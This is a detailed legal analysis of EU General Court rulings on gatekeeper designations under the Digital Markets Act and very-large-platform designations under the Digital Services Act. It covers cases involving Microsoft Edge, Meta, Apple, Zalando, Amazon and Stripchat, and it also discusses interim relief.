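The strongest evidence against Microsoft was the way it promoted Edge. Windows opened links in Edge by default, and people who used Edge to download another browser saw a message discouraging them. The Commission looked at how well this worked. On Windows computers, people spent 20 to 30 per cent of their browsing time in Edge between September 2022 and August 2023, compared with 50 to 60 per cent in Chrome and 10 to 20 per cent in Firefox. The Commission also surveyed companies that depend on browsers, such as website owners and developers, and fewer than a third considered Edge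 important or crucial.

Microsoft's search engine, Bing, avoided designation because of a similar comparison. Its share of EU usage across all devices was 3 to 5 per cent, far below Google Search's. Edge accounted for 70 to 80 per cent of Bing searches, but this dependence on Edge did not show that businesses relied on either service.

### Opera's challenge to the Edge exemption

A company that escapes designation has little reason to sue, but its competitors may. If the Commission had designated Edge, Microsoft would have had to show its users a choice screen, which lists browsers they can pick as their default. The Norwegian browser company Opera had already appeared on the choice screens for Chrome and Safari in every member state. In July 2024, it asked the General Court to annul Edge's exemption (Official Journal of the European Union, *Action brought on 11 July 2024*, 2024).

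The Commission argued that Opera had no right to sue, partly because it had answered the Commission's questions late and incompletely during the investigation. The judges disagreed. They said the Commission could not hold Opera's limited contribution against it, because competitors have no right to take part in a market investigation unless the Commission approaches them. The exemption also affected Opera more than most companies. Its browser was used nearly as much as Edge, and a choice screen would have shown it to about as many users as it already had.

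Opera lost on the substance on 2 September 2026. The General Court of the European Union's *Digital Markets Act* (2026), a press release, summarises the ruling, and PPC Land goes through the arguments in detail:

- Opera said that comparing browsers' usage amounted to defining a market, which the Act's preamble excludes. The court replied that the Commission had compared services without deciding which products or countries made up a market.
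- Opera said that Edge mattered on personal computers even if few people used it on phones. The court replied that the Act treats web browsers as one category, whatever the device.
- Opera said that on a new Windows computer people had to use Edge to download any other browser. The court accepted this but noted that Chrome and Firefox had overcome the obstacle.
- Opera said that the Commission should have examined factors such as network effects and the cost of switching. The court replied that the Act prescribes these for a different procedure, in which the Commission designates companies below the thresholds.

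The court added that the Commission must investigate diligently and cannot rely only on what the company seeking an exemption submits. Opera had not identified any specific material that the Commission had ignored.

The European Commission welcomed the ruling as strengthening legal certainty about rebuttals. Opera had until mid-November 2026 to appeal to the Court of Justice.

Although Opera lost, its right to sue is useful. If only designated companies could sue, nobody would challenge the Commission in court for being too lenient. But a competitor with no right to take part in the investigation will often struggle to show what the Commission overlooked.

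### Why Messenger stayed on the list

Meta challenged the designation of two services connected to Facebook, Messenger for private messages and Marketplace for classified advertisements. On 3 June 2026, the General Court of the European Union upheld the designation of Messenger and annulled that of Marketplace (*Judgment of the General Court*, 2026).

Meta argued that Messenger was part of the Facebook social network because it was only Facebook's chat function. Everyone on Messenger had a Facebook account, and at least 80 per cent of its monthly users also used other parts of Facebook. The court answered that this overlap merely reflected Meta's decision to require a Facebook login. Most people opened Messenger through a separate phone app, and they could keep using it after deactivating their Facebook account. Meta also listed Messenger as a separate service in its own financial reports.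 Under an annex to the Act, companies are to treat connected services as distinct if they belong to different categories, as messaging and social networking do.

Meta also argued that the Commission should count only people who used Messenger separately from Facebook, but under the annex anyone who takes part in one conversation a month is a user. Meta further objected that the number of business users was based on data from a single week in 2020. The judges pointed out that Meta had supplied this data itself and had offered nothing better.

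In its attempted rebuttal, Meta said that Messenger carried at most 5 per cent of communications between businesses and consumers, most of which took place by telephone and email. Microsoft's Edge had escaped designation with a similar figure, 5.8 per cent of page views, but that was a share among browsers only, not among every way of reaching a customer or website. Among messaging apps, Messenger was second only to WhatsApp in the countries covered by a report from EU telecoms regulators.

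The court rejected the figure from Meta's wider comparison because Meta had taken the method from competition law without explaining why it was relevant here, though the court did not exclude the comparison in principle. Meta had also cited a finding that 73 per cent of people used more than one messaging service, but this covered only Germany in 2021. Meta first submitted evidence that businesses could not start conversations on Messenger during the court case, which was too late.

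Finally, Meta complained that the Commission had treated Gmail, Outlook, iMessage and Samsung's browser more leniently. The General Court held that the Commission must judge each service individually and is not bound by its earlier decisions about other companies. Meta had not shown that the services were comparable. Gmail users, for example, can write to people who use any other email provider, but Messenger had no equivalent feature. Companies can therefore use the earlier exemptions as a guide to what evidence works, but they cannot demand the same result by citing them.

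### Marketplace and the duty to give reasons

To designate Marketplace, the Commission had to show that it was an online intermediation service, which must allow businesses to offer goods or services to consumers. Meta said that Marketplace was for private individuals selling to each other. Meta did not officially identify business sellers, so the Commission used a measure from Meta's internal systems, the "power seller", meaning a user who posted at least 28 listings in any month of the year, at least 80 per cent of them in the same category. By this measure, Marketplace had more than 100,000 business users in each year from 2020 to 2022, ten times the threshold.

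On 31 July 2023, five weeks before the designation, Meta limited each user to 20 listings a month in any category, and to five for cars, car parts or property. No user could then be a power seller, because that required at least 23 listings in one category (80 per cent of 28, rounded up). Meta had announced the limits in its notification on 3 July and confirmed on 3 August that they were in force.

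The Commission nevertheless described them in its decision as "future limitations". It said that somebody posting 20 furniture listings a month could still be a business, depending on the circumstances, but did not say which ones. It also maintained that it had to use information from the previous three financial years, and that changes in 2023 therefore made no difference.

The General Court found this approach wrong in law. Under the Act, the Commission looks back over three years to decide whether a company has met the user thresholds for long enough. Whether a service belongs to a listed category is a separate question, which the Commission must answer on the facts at the time of its decision. The Commission accepted at the hearing that the 2023 changes were relevant, but argued that it had considered them anyway. If it had, the legal error alone would not justify annulment.

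The outcome therefore depended on the reasons the Commission gave in its decision. EU law requires the Commission to explain a decision clearly enough for the company to understand it and for a court to review it, although it need not discuss every fact. The judges found the passage about the new limits vague and hypothetical. The Commission itself had chosen the power-seller measure, but it never explained how Marketplace could still have business users once nobody could meet that measure. Three screenshots of recent listings by apparent businesses did not make up for the missing explanation.

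The Commission gave better explanations in court, where it said that a user could still post 240 listings a year in one category and that a single listing might offer many items for sale. The judges noted that neither point appeared in the decision. They also said that a purely formal change to a platform's terms would not normally take it out of its legal category, but that the Commission still had to explain how it had taken the change into account.

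The law firm De Bandt, in *Procedural rigor meets digital regulation*, considers the lack of reasons more fundamental than the mistake about the period. The finding on reasons also restores some balance between the two sides, because the Commission cannot defend a designation in court with reasons it left out, just as a company cannot bring new rebuttal evidence there.

The ruling does not make it easy for companies to avoid designation by changing a product just before the deadline. The Commission could have used another sign of business activity, such as sellers advertising the same new goods every week, and explained why it still applied after July. If a change really removes businesses from a service, the Act has much less reason to cover it.

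### What Meta's victory was worth

Marketplace had lost its designation more than a year before the judgment. On 5 March 2024, after taking further steps to exclude business sellers, Meta asked the Commission to remove it. The Commission agreed on 23 April 2025 because Marketplace had fewer than 10,000 business users in 2024. According to the Commission's annual report, this was the first time it had removed a service from a designation.

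Meta was still allowed to continue its lawsuit, because a withdrawal applies only from its own date, while an annulment cancels the designation from the start. Marketplace had been subject to the Act's duties from 7 March 2024 until the withdrawal, about thirteen and a half months. The judgment removed the legal basis for those duties, but it could not return the time and money Meta had spent meeting them.

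An annulment can support a claim for damages, though such claims are hard to win. In a recent case reported by the European Commission, the Italian bank BdM Banca sought compensation for an unlawful Commission decision on state aid. The Court of Justice found the breach serious enough for liability, but the bank got nothing because it had not proved that the decision directly caused its losses. Meta would also have to prove direct causation, and would have to separate the cost of the designation from the cost of changes it made to escape designation.

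Euronews' *EU court partially sides with Meta* (2026) called the ruling "a significant setback" for the Commission, while the Commission described its impact as limited. The Commission is right about Marketplace, because Meta gained more in practice from removing business sellers and asking for a review than from winning in court. The judgment matters more for later designations, because the Commission now has to properly address any relevant change a company makes while its case is open.

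### Why Apple's five app stores counted as one

Apple runs separate app stores for the iPhone, iPad, Mac, Apple Watch and Apple TV. It told the Commission that these were five services and that only the iPhone store met the thresholds. The Commission treated them as a single service, so the designation also covered stores that were too small to qualify alone.

The *Judgment of the General Court* (2026) in Apple's case, delivered on 8 July, upheld this approach. Under the Act's annex, services in the same category are distinct only if consumers or businesses use them for different purposes. Apple submitted evidence that people visited the stores at different rates and downloaded different kinds of apps. The judges replied that developers offered apps and users obtained them in every store, and that the differences came from the devices.

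Apple objected that the Commission had treated its operating systems separately for each type of device. The court accepted the different treatment of operating systems and app stores, because an operating system controls the basic functions of particular hardware, while an app store connects buyers and sellers. Apple also complained that every future app store would automatically fall under the designation. The court replied that an app store's category does not depend on the device, and that Apple can ask for a review if the facts change substantially.

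Meta wanted two services counted as one, and Apple wanted one counted as several, but both lost under the same annex. Those outcomes make it harder for a company to get below a threshold by describing its products differently. They also mean that a small store can face heavy duties because it is grouped with larger ones. That is easier to defend when, as the Commission found here, developers face much the same rules and tools in every store.

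### What Apple could not challenge

Apple also challenged a duty that follows from designation. Article 6(7) of the Act requires it to let other companies' products work with features of iOS, the iPhone's operating system. Apple argued that this requirement was disproportionate and violated its right to property.

A company challenging an EU decision can argue that a legal provision is invalid only if that provision is the legal basis of the decision or has a direct legal connection with it. The General Court held that Article 6(7) met neither condition. The Commission had designated Apple under Article 3, which sets out who is a gatekeeper. The duties then applied automatically under the Act, and the Commission did not discuss them in its designation decision. The court therefore did not consider whether Article 6(7) was lawful.

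Apple argued that it could challenge the law only after breaking it. The court disagreed, because the Commission can adopt a decision specifying how a gatekeeper must comply without accusing it of an infringement. Apple could contest Article 6(7) in a lawsuit against such a decision. A gatekeeper may also ask the Commission to start the process, though the Commission can decline. According to its annual report, the Commission adopted two such decisions in 2025, specifying how iOS must work with other companies' devices.

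This separation keeps a dispute about who is a gatekeeper from growing into a dispute about the whole Act. It disadvantages the company, which has six months to comply with a duty even if no court has yet examined whether that duty is legal.

The Commission had exempted iMessage but still classified it as a messaging service of the kind the Act covers. Apple asked the court to cancel this classification in three decisions: the one designating Apple's other services, the one opening the investigation into iMessage and the one closing it. The court declared all these complaints inadmissible because the classification had no binding effect on Apple. The Act's duties apply to a service only once the Commission lists it as an important gateway.

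Apple feared that competitors or national telecoms regulators would use the classification against it. The court replied that national regulators apply a separate law and need not follow the Commission's view. The Commission would also have to assess iMessage again before designating it. A company that wins an exemption therefore has to accept reasoning it dislikes, but it can contest that reasoning if the Commission later designates the service.

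### Which grounds succeed before the Commission and in court

Companies have had the most success before the Commission by arguing that a service is not an important gateway even though it meets the thresholds. All twelve exemptions were granted on this ground. Where the Commission gave detailed reasons, the most persuasive evidence was low usage compared with other services of the same type. Arguing that the service did not meet the thresholds worked for Marketplace in 2025, but only after Meta had changed the product. Arguments about a service's category have been less successful, and the Commission rejected them for TikTok, Messenger, Marketplace, iMessage and Apple's app stores.

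No company has won a court challenge over whether a service that met the thresholds was in fact a gatekeeper. ByteDance and Meta failed to overturn the Commission's rejection of their rebuttals, and Opera failed to overturn its acceptance of another company's. The judges check whether the Commission made a mistake with the evidence it had, so a party that only weighs that evidence differently will usually lose.

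Meta disputed the category in which the Commission had placed Marketplace, and the judges annulled the designation because the Commission had looked at the wrong period and explained its decision badly. They did not decide that Marketplace fell outside the category. With the same facts and a better explanation, the Commission might have won.

Apple's case shows that a company cannot challenge its designation as a way to attack the duties that follow from it. The case does not settle whether a company could successfully challenge the thresholds themselves, which are part of the legal basis for a designation. There are only four judgments and ByteDance's appeal is pending, so the pattern could change. For now, a company with good evidence about how people use its service should put that evidence in its notification, and go to court mainly when the Commission has ignored an important fact or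 failed to explain its answer.

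## Very large platforms under the Digital Services Act, where no rebuttal is allowed

Edge had more than 45 million monthly users, but Microsoft avoided its designation under the Digital Markets Act by showing that few businesses depended on the browser. The Digital Services Act, which governs how online services deal with illegal content and other risks to their users, does not allow this kind of argument. The Commission must designate any platform that has enough users, however harmless it is.

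### What Article 33 requires

Article 33 of the Act sets the threshold at an average of 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. The legal term for these users is "active recipients", which includes anyone who sees content on the platform, even if they never register or buy anything.

Platforms must publish their user counts every six months. The Commission can base a designation on those counts, on figures it requests from the company or on any other information it has. Before designating Amazon, the Commission sent the company its preliminary findings and informed Luxembourg, where Amazon has its EU base. A newly designated service has about four months to comply. Roblox and Reddit, which the Commission designated in August 2026 along with ChatGPT, have until the end of December, according to Telecompaper's *ChatGPT, Roblox, Reddit designated under EU's Digital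 Services Act*.

A very large online platform must assess the risks its service creates for society, reduce them and pay for independent audits. It must also publish a database of its advertisements, give researchers access to data and offer recommendations that do not rely on profiling its users. The Commission supervises these duties, charges the platform an annual supervision fee and can fine it up to 6 per cent of its worldwide turnover. Smaller platforms have fewer duties, which national authorities enforce.

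According to *EU General Court Issues Judgments on the Digital Services Act*, a commentary by the law firm Mason Hayes & Curran, many companies publish only a statement that they have fewer than 45 million users, and the General Court noted this practice without criticising it. Outsiders cannot tell from such a statement whether a platform has 5 million users or 44 million, although the Commission can ask for the number.

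A platform that objects to its designation can still contest its user count, its category or the rule itself. Zalando contested all three. Amazon accepted its user count and challenged the rule. The owner of the pornography site Stripchat mainly contested its user count but also challenged the rule. All three companies lost in the General Court.

### How Zalando reduced 83 million users to 31 million

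In early 2023 Zalando reported about 83.3 million monthly users. Its site offers Zalando's own stock, which makes up more than 60 per cent of its sales, alongside products from outside merchants in its Partner Programme. Zalando and the Commission agreed that only people who had seen the merchants' information should count, because the Act covers services that store and publish information from others.

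Zalando had no direct record of who those people were, so it estimated their number from the value of the merchants' sales. The estimate was about 31 million of its 83.3 million users, according to A&L Goodbody's *Zalando v Commission* (2025). Zalando had to exclude more than 38.3 million users, or 46 per cent, to fall below the threshold, and its method excluded about 63 per cent. The estimate could have been 13 million too low and still kept Zalando below the threshold.

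The General Court rejected this method because the share of money spent on partner products is a poor measure of the share of people who saw them. Someone who looks at a merchant's trainers and then buys a coat from Zalando itself adds nothing to the merchant's sales but has still seen the merchant's offer. The relevant number was how many people had been exposed to the merchants' information, whether or not they bought anything.

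Counting by month makes exposure even more likely. Suppose everyone visited Zalando four times a month, and each visit independently had a one in four chance of showing a partner product. About 32 per cent of users would see no partner product all month (0.75⁴), and the other 68 per cent, or 57 million people, would count. Zalando needed the exposed share to be below 54 per cent.

The shop's design made a low share even less plausible. The Court of Justice of the European Union explained in its press release that when Zalando and a merchant sold the same product, the shop used a single page with identical text and pictures, and shoppers learned who the seller was only after choosing a size or other specification. Because Zalando could not identify which of its users had seen merchants' information, the Commission was entitled to treat all 83 million as exposed to it.

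Zalando gives a lower figure on its website: 27 million customers a month "directly exposed" to partners' products, which would be about a third of its users. The word "directly" matters because a shopper who looks at a shared product page and then buys from Zalando has also seen information from a merchant.

### Who bears the cost of missing data

The Act lets the Commission set a counting method in a delegated act, a set of binding rules that supplements a law. It had not done so when Zalando was designated, and the General Court held that each company must in that case choose its own reliable method, which must not underestimate the number of users. Mason Hayes & Curran conclude that a company effectively has to overcount if it cannot identify repeat visitors, filter out bots or separate the users of its own content without processing more personal data.

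Companies can exclude unintended visits from their user counts, and many ignore people who leave within a set time, ranging from 3 to 45 seconds (Zalando chose 10). But they cannot exclude people they know have seen the content merely because those people refused cookies, used the mobile app or live in a country where the company does not deliver.

Gouache's *Presumption of exposure to third-party content*, another law firm's commentary, describes the Zalando ruling in terms of a presumption and a burden of proof. On this reading, the Digital Services Act lets a company rebut the presumption that its visitors were exposed to third-party content. A company with good records can show, for example, that half its visitors never encountered an outside seller, but it cannot contest its designation by showing that the sellers are harmless.

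Putting the burden on the company makes sense because the company designs the site and holds the logs. If missing data counted in a company's favour, the easiest way to avoid designation would be to record as little as possible. The ruling also affects other mixed services. The law firm Slaughter and May gives the example of streaming services that offer licensed music alongside user-uploaded videos, and suggests that such companies may want to revisit their user counts.

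However, the rule gives a company near the threshold a reason to track its visitors more closely, which would reduce their privacy. Sampling could limit this harm. If Zalando had followed the page views of 10,000 randomly chosen users for a month, it could have estimated the share exposed to merchants to within about one percentage point. It would still have had to account for visitors it could not follow, such as those who refuse cookies, and persuade the Commission that they behaved like the rest. The ruling does not seem to prevent sampling, because the court accepted that Zalando could count only the people exposed to merchants if it could do so reliably.

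### Zalando's arguments about the category and the rule

Zalando argued that the Partner Programme was not an intermediary service because Zalando checks and edits the descriptions and photographs that merchants supply. Under an older EU law on electronic commerce, a site that takes an active part in presenting a seller's offer can lose its protection from liability for that offer. Zalando wanted the same test used to decide whether the Digital Services Act applied.

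The General Court refused to carry the test over. The information still came at least partly from the merchants, so Zalando was storing and publishing information from others. Zalando calls this result a paradox, arguing that if customers can't tell its content from its partners', all of it should count as Zalando's. But the Act classifies content by its source, whether or not customers can identify that source. The opposite result would also have let a marketplace avoid the Act by lightly editing every listing.

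Zalando first argued that the rule violated legal certainty, the principle that people must be able to tell what the law requires of them. It noted that some platforms had counted all visitors, while others had counted only logged-in customers. The court replied that the concept of an active recipient has to fit very different services, and that some uncertainty does not make a law invalid. Other companies that counted incorrectly might be breaching the Act, but their errors would not make the Act itself defective. The Digital Markets Act's more detailed instructions for counting users did not change this conclusion.

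Zalando also argued that the number of users is a poor way to identify dangerous platforms. The judges asked only whether the criterion was manifestly inappropriate and found it was not, because a marketplace of this size could bring dangerous or illegal products to a large part of the population. Zalando had to pay the Commission's legal costs as well as its own, according to Courthouse News' *Court compels online fashion giant Zalando to follow EU's toughest digital rules* (2025).

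### Amazon's attack on the rule

Amazon had published a user count above 45 million and did not dispute it. It argued that Article 33(1), which sets the threshold, was unlawful because it subjected marketplaces to duties designed for social networks and search engines. The General Court dismissed the action on 19 November 2025.

The judges first held that Amazon could raise this argument, because Article 33(1) was the legal basis of its designation. They also agreed to examine the duties in Articles 34 to 43, since Amazon claimed that the threshold unlawfully applied those duties to marketplaces. When Apple later challenged its designation under the Digital Markets Act, it failed to get one of its duties under that law reviewed. The two rulings are hard to reconcile, because under both laws the duties follow automatically from designation. The difference may be partly that Apple challenged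 the duty itself, while Amazon challenged the provision that decides which platforms have such duties.

On the substance, Amazon mainly argued that marketplaces do not create systemic risks, which the Act requires very large platforms to control. It said that "marketplaces do not constitute a 'system'", Courthouse News reported. The General Court instead defined a risk as systemic if it threatens society in general because it could reach a large share of people in the EU, according to *Amazon EU Sàrl v European Commission*, a case analysis by Columbia University's Global Freedom of Expression.

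Marketplaces can create such risks through the sale of illegal products, harmful content in reviews and advertisements, and unsafe or misleading sales practices (Pingen, 2025, in *GC*). A faulty phone charger that might injure a few people if sold on a small site could injure thousands on a site with 50 million users.

In banking, by contrast, a systemic risk is usually defined as one that spreads, as when one bank's failure brings down others. EU Law Analysis (2026) agrees that the judgment moves away from a narrow idea of contagion, but argues that financial thinking about systemic risk is still relevant. If a risk becomes systemic by reaching many people, almost every platform that meets the designation threshold of 45 million users poses a systemic risk, because very few platforms pose no risk at all.

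Amazon then relied on five rights in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. The court's answers are in *DSA* (2025), a press release from the Court of Justice of the EU, and in Pingen.

Amazon's strongest argument was that the duties interfere with its freedom to conduct a business. The judges agreed that they do, because the duties can be expensive, affect how a company organises its work and require complex technical solutions. But they found the interference justified by the aim of preventing systemic risks, including risks to consumers. Amazon's argument based on its right to property was weaker, because the duties are mainly administrative and leave the company in possession of its platform. Any interference with that right would have been justified for the same reasons.

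Amazon argued that the Act violated equal treatment by treating it like a social network while sparing smaller marketplaces and ordinary retailers. The judges held that legislators could treat all very large platforms alike because marketplaces may also create systemic risks. Smaller marketplaces differ in the scale of their risks, and retailers do not host content from millions of outside sellers.

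Amazon also argued that the duty to offer recommendations without profiling interferes with its freedom of expression by limiting how it can present products. The court accepted that the duty restricts commercial expression but considered the restriction small. Amazon can still design its recommendations as it likes, and customers who prefer the profiled version can choose it.

The last right protected private life and confidential information. The judges said that the public database of advertisements and researchers' access to data interfere with this right. But the database contains no personal data about users, and researchers can obtain data only under strict security and confidentiality conditions.

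The standard of review did much to decide the case. According to A&L Goodbody's *Amazon v Commission*, a measure that interferes with Charter rights to protect consumers is unlawful only if it is "manifestly inappropriate". Amazon therefore had to show that no reasonable legislator could have included large marketplaces, and a few well-known kinds of dangerous product are enough to defeat that claim. It was not enough to show that marketplaces are less risky than social networks, or that legislators could have drawn a better line.

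### Stripchat and the visits that did not count

Technius, a Cypriot company, runs Stripchat. The Commission designated the site on 20 December 2023, and Technius sued in February 2024. Its dispute over the user count was simpler than Zalando's. Technius took traffic data from the analytics company Similarweb and removed "bounce" visits, which reduced its count to 31.8 million monthly users. The Commission accepted the data but refused to exclude those visits, and counted about 62 million.

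Technius had therefore deducted nearly half its users, though deducting a little over a quarter would have put it below the threshold. In *Statement in Intervention*, a submission for the free-speech organisation ARTICLE 19 in support of the Commission, Husovec (2024) argued that the deduction had no basis in the Act. On 14 October 2026 the General Court upheld the Commission's method, according to Punto Informatico's *Stripchat deve rispettare il DSA*.

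A bounce usually means a visit that ends after a single page, however long it lasts, so someone who follows a link to one live video and watches it for an hour can count as a bounce. Other platforms may ignore visitors who leave within seconds, and a time limit like that is a much better way to remove people who arrived by accident.

Technius also argued that the law was too uncertain, that the Commission had treated it unequally and that the Commission had infringed its right to be heard. InfoEUROPA's *Sentencia TGUE. Asunto T-134/24. Technius LTD/Comisión* (2026) lists these among the issues in the judgment, and none of them led to an annulment. As in ByteDance's case, a breach of the right to be heard leads to annulment only if a proper hearing might have changed the result. A platform will rarely be able to show this under the Digital Services Act, because its comments can help only if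 they bear on the user count or the category of service.

The Commission had ended Stripchat's designation by the time the court heard the case in November 2025. The judges found that Technius still had an interest in suing and ruled on the substance. As with Meta's Marketplace, only an annulment could remove the designation for the period before it ended.

Technius still had reason to challenge Stripchat's designation after it ended. The Commission was investigating whether Stripchat had broken the rules for very large platforms, and Technius would have a strong defence if Stripchat should never have been designated. Technius has also sued over a supervisory fee that the Commission set in November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Technius filed lawsuit over supervisory fee applicable to Stripchat*. If platforms lost the right to sue when their designation ended, the Commission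 could avoid an unfavourable judgment by withdrawing a doubtful designation shortly before the hearing.

The ruling confirms that Stripchat had the stricter duties while it was designated. The designation has ended, so Punto Informatico is wrong to conclude that Stripchat must meet them now. *Stripchat urges EU court to annul 2023 DSA designation* (Brandstätter, 2025) reports that Technius relied at the hearing on new user numbers, which it said showed that the site should never have been in the highest class. EU courts normally judge a decision on the facts at the time it was taken, so later figures help only if they show how many users a site had then.

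### The fee rulings and the form of a counting method

The annual supervisory fee also depends on the number of monthly users. To calculate the fees for 2023, the Commission applied a common method based on data from outside firms instead of relying on each company's own count. It attached a description of the method to each fee decision. Meta and TikTok challenged their fees.

The EU General Court ruled for the companies on 10 September 2025, in *TikTok Technology v Commission* (2025) and a parallel judgment for Meta. It held that the Commission should have adopted the method in a delegated act, because the method was an essential part of setting the fee. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, can block a delegated act but not a decision addressed to one company.

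Although Meta and TikTok won, the court found no error affecting their obligation to pay. According to its press release on the fees, it also kept the effects of the annulled decisions in place for up to 12 months after the judgments became final. This gave the Commission time to adopt the method properly and issue new decisions. The court did not rule on the companies' objections to the method itself.

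One week earlier, in Zalando's case, the same court had held that the Commission could designate platforms without a delegated act on counting users. The cases differ because Zalando chose its own method and the Commission only judged whether it was reliable, whereas for the fees the Commission imposed a single method on every company. That method was therefore a general rule and had to take the form that the Act prescribes for such rules.

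Companies can therefore be right that a common method is needed and still lose when they challenge their designation on the ground that none exists. The court also said that "active recipient" has the same meaning throughout the Act, but it allowed the Commission to use different data sources for different purposes. Mason Hayes & Curran note that the resulting counts may differ widely. The DSA Observatory's *On the importance of “average monthly active recipients” (AMAR)* argues that the Commission should have to set one method for published counts, designations and fees.

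That would be better than the present arrangement, in which a platform with 46 million users by one reasonable method and 43 million by another has to guess which the Commission will accept. Even Husovec, who supported the Commission against Technius, thinks the Commission should prepare a delegated act once it has enough evidence and has consulted the public. A&L Goodbody suggested after the Zalando ruling that the Commission was under less pressure to do this, but the fee rulings restored some of that pressure a day after the firm published its note.

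### What the appeals could change

Zalando and Amazon have both appealed to the Court of Justice, and Peers reported no judgment in either case in his October 2026 update. Because appeals concern only questions of law, Zalando cannot ask for a new estimate of how many shoppers saw partner products. It can argue that the General Court misread the term "active recipient" or was wrong to make the company bear the consequences of missing data. If Zalando won on the second point, the Commission would need its own evidence of exposure before designating a mixed service.

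Amazon's case is almost entirely about law, so the appeal could reopen the whole dispute. If Amazon won because the threshold is unlawful for marketplaces, the threshold could not support the designation of any marketplace. The Commission has also appealed, although it won. It may want the Court of Justice to reverse the rejection of its argument that parts of Amazon's action were inadmissible.

### Whether low-risk platforms should have a way out

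Zalando has published evidence that its risks are small. Between 25 August and 30 September 2023, when it had a range of 1.8 million items, users sent it 414 notices about partners' products, and only two led it to remove content. Other very large platforms reported thousands or millions of removals. The figures come from Zalando and cover only five weeks, and users do not report every problem with a product. Even so, a fashion shop that screens every listing seems unlikely to be as dangerous as a large social network.

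Husovec answers this complaint by separating designation from the duties that follow. The number of users is the only test for designation, because nobody can foresee all the risks of a service. A designated platform then assesses its own risks, and the Act requires its countermeasures to be proportionate to them, so a platform with few risks has less to do. If the Commission demands too much, the platform can challenge that demand, including on the ground that it violates the platform's rights.

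The timing of Zalando's figures supports him, because they come from a report that Zalando had to publish after the Commission designated it a very large platform in April 2023. To decide on a rebuttal before designation, the Commission would have needed the kind of evidence that risk assessments, audits and researchers produce afterwards. Without it, the Commission would have had to rely mostly on the company's own account. Technius, for instance, described Stripchat as free of political debate and echo chambers. Husovec replied that the Act also covers the protection of children and the spread of intimate images without consent, which are obvious concerns on a pornography site.

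Rebuttal is also more useful under the Digital Markets Act. A gatekeeper has to follow largely the same rules however powerful its service is, so a wrong designation imposes the full burden. A rebuttal there concerns how much businesses depend on a service, which can often be measured, for example by a browser's share of page views. The risks covered by the Digital Services Act, such as those to children or elections, are much harder to measure.

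But only some of the duties under the Digital Services Act become lighter when a platform poses less risk. A low-risk platform still has to pay for audits, build the advertising database, maintain a compliance department and answer researchers' requests. Its supervisory fee depends on its number of users, not its level of risk. Husovec describes such costs as a consequence of serving a large part of the European population. That justification is reasonable for Amazon, but less so for a company that barely exceeds the threshold and has few problems for an auditor to find.

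Denying platforms a rebuttal at designation is justified because it prevents long disputes about risks that nobody has yet examined. The case for keeping every fixed duty in place year after year is weaker. After several audits that found few problems, the Commission would have much better evidence about a platform than it had at designation. Legislators could then let the Commission require less frequent audits while keeping the platform designated, so that the Commission could quickly restore the full duties if the service changed.

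## What happens to the obligations while a challenge is pending

Zalando waited 26 months for the General Court to decide whether it was a very large online platform, and it had to meet the duties of one for about 24 of those months. Under Article 278 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, a lawsuit against an EU designation has no suspensive effect, so the designation binds the company until a court annuls it. The courts explain this rule by a presumption that the decisions of EU institutions are lawful. To escape its duties sooner, a company has to apply for interim relief, a court order that suspends some or all obligations until the judgment.

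### What the applicant has to show

The president of the EU General Court normally decides these applications. The court's interim order in *Amazon Services Europe v Commission* (2023) sets out the conditions.

The company first needs an arguable case. One argument that does not look unfounded is enough, for instance one that raises a difficult legal question the court can only answer after a full examination. This standard is much lower than the "high degree of plausibility" that ByteDance had to show in its rebuttal.

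The second condition is urgency. The company must prove that it will probably suffer serious and irreparable harm before the judgment. Lost money does not usually count, because a company that wins can sue the EU for damages. It does count if the loss would threaten the company's survival or make it permanently lose a large part of its market, or if nobody could calculate the loss. Harm to other people, such as the merchants who sell through Amazon, does not make an application urgent.

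The judge may then balance the interests on both sides by asking whether a later annulment could still undo the effects of the duties, and whether a suspension would undermine the law if the company lost. The application fails if any one condition is not met.

### Why ByteDance was refused

ByteDance sued on 16 November 2023 and applied for interim relief four days later. TikTok's duties under the Digital Markets Act were due to begin in early March 2024. ByteDance mainly wanted relief from two of them, a limit on combining users' data and a duty to describe how TikTok profiles its users. Marc van der Woude, the president of the General Court, refused the application on 9 February 2024 without a hearing.

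A gatekeeper must send the Commission an independently audited description of its profiling techniques and publish an overview. ByteDance said this would reveal TikTok's strategy to its competitors. Van der Woude answered that the full description would go only to the Commission and the European Data Protection Board, and that the Act forbids officials from disclosing professional secrets. ByteDance would write the public overview itself and could leave out anything confidential. ByteDance had not explained what the sensitive information was or why a competitor would value it. If the Commission later demanded too much disclosure, ByteDance could challenge that demand separately.

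The limit on combining data requires a gatekeeper to get its users' consent before it uses their personal data across services. ByteDance wanted to use its knowledge of TikTok's users to enter another business, whose identity the court kept confidential. ByteDance said the harm could be "existential" because established competitors might take over the market while the case was pending.

Van der Woude considered this harm hypothetical. ByteDance had not shown that the consent rule would apply to its plans and had no evidence that users would refuse. The harm was also financial, and ByteDance had supplied almost no figures to show it was serious. It argued that nobody could quantify the loss, but had submitted an estimate itself. The General Court had also agreed to hear the main case quickly, which left competitors less time to take the market.

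ByteDance could also have sought a suspension under Article 9 of the Digital Markets Act, but had not done so. Article 9 lets a gatekeeper ask the Commission to suspend a particular duty if exceptional circumstances beyond the gatekeeper's control mean that compliance would endanger the viability of its business in the EU. Few companies large enough to be gatekeepers could show that.

Because ByteDance failed on urgency, the president did not consider whether it had an arguable case. It very probably had one, since the General Court later found several errors in the Commission's reasoning.

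### How Amazon won a suspension and lost it

On 6 July 2023, Amazon applied to suspend two of its duties under the Digital Services Act: offering customers recommendations that do not rely on profiling, and publishing a searchable archive of advertisements. The archive had to show who was behind each advertisement, how long it ran, whom it targeted and how many people it reached. On 28 July, the General Court suspended the designation as a precaution while it considered the application. On 27 September, the court's president, Marc van der Woude, granted the application in part.

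Van der Woude refused to suspend the duty on recommendations. He reasoned that customers might not choose the version without profiling, and that Amazon could tell them what they would lose by choosing it. If some customers left for other shops, the loss would be financial. Amazon had estimated it at between $500 million and $3.8 billion, and he took the estimate as a sign that Amazon could later claim the money in damages.

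Applicants must give enough figures to prove that the harm is serious, but a full estimate suggests that money could repair it. Amazon could have avoided this problem by showing that the loss threatened its survival, which it did not claim.

Van der Woude treated the advertising archive differently. In assessing urgency, he assumed that the information in it was confidential, as Amazon claimed. Competitors could use the archive to study the campaigns of Amazon's advertisers, and a later annulment could not undo what they had learned. He also found that the balance of interests favoured Amazon, noting that a suspension would only preserve the existing situation for a limited time.

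Less than five months later, the same judge rejected ByteDance's fears about disclosure. The main difference from the earlier case was that ByteDance could decide what to put in its overview of TikTok's profiling, while the Digital Services Act lists what an advertising archive must contain.

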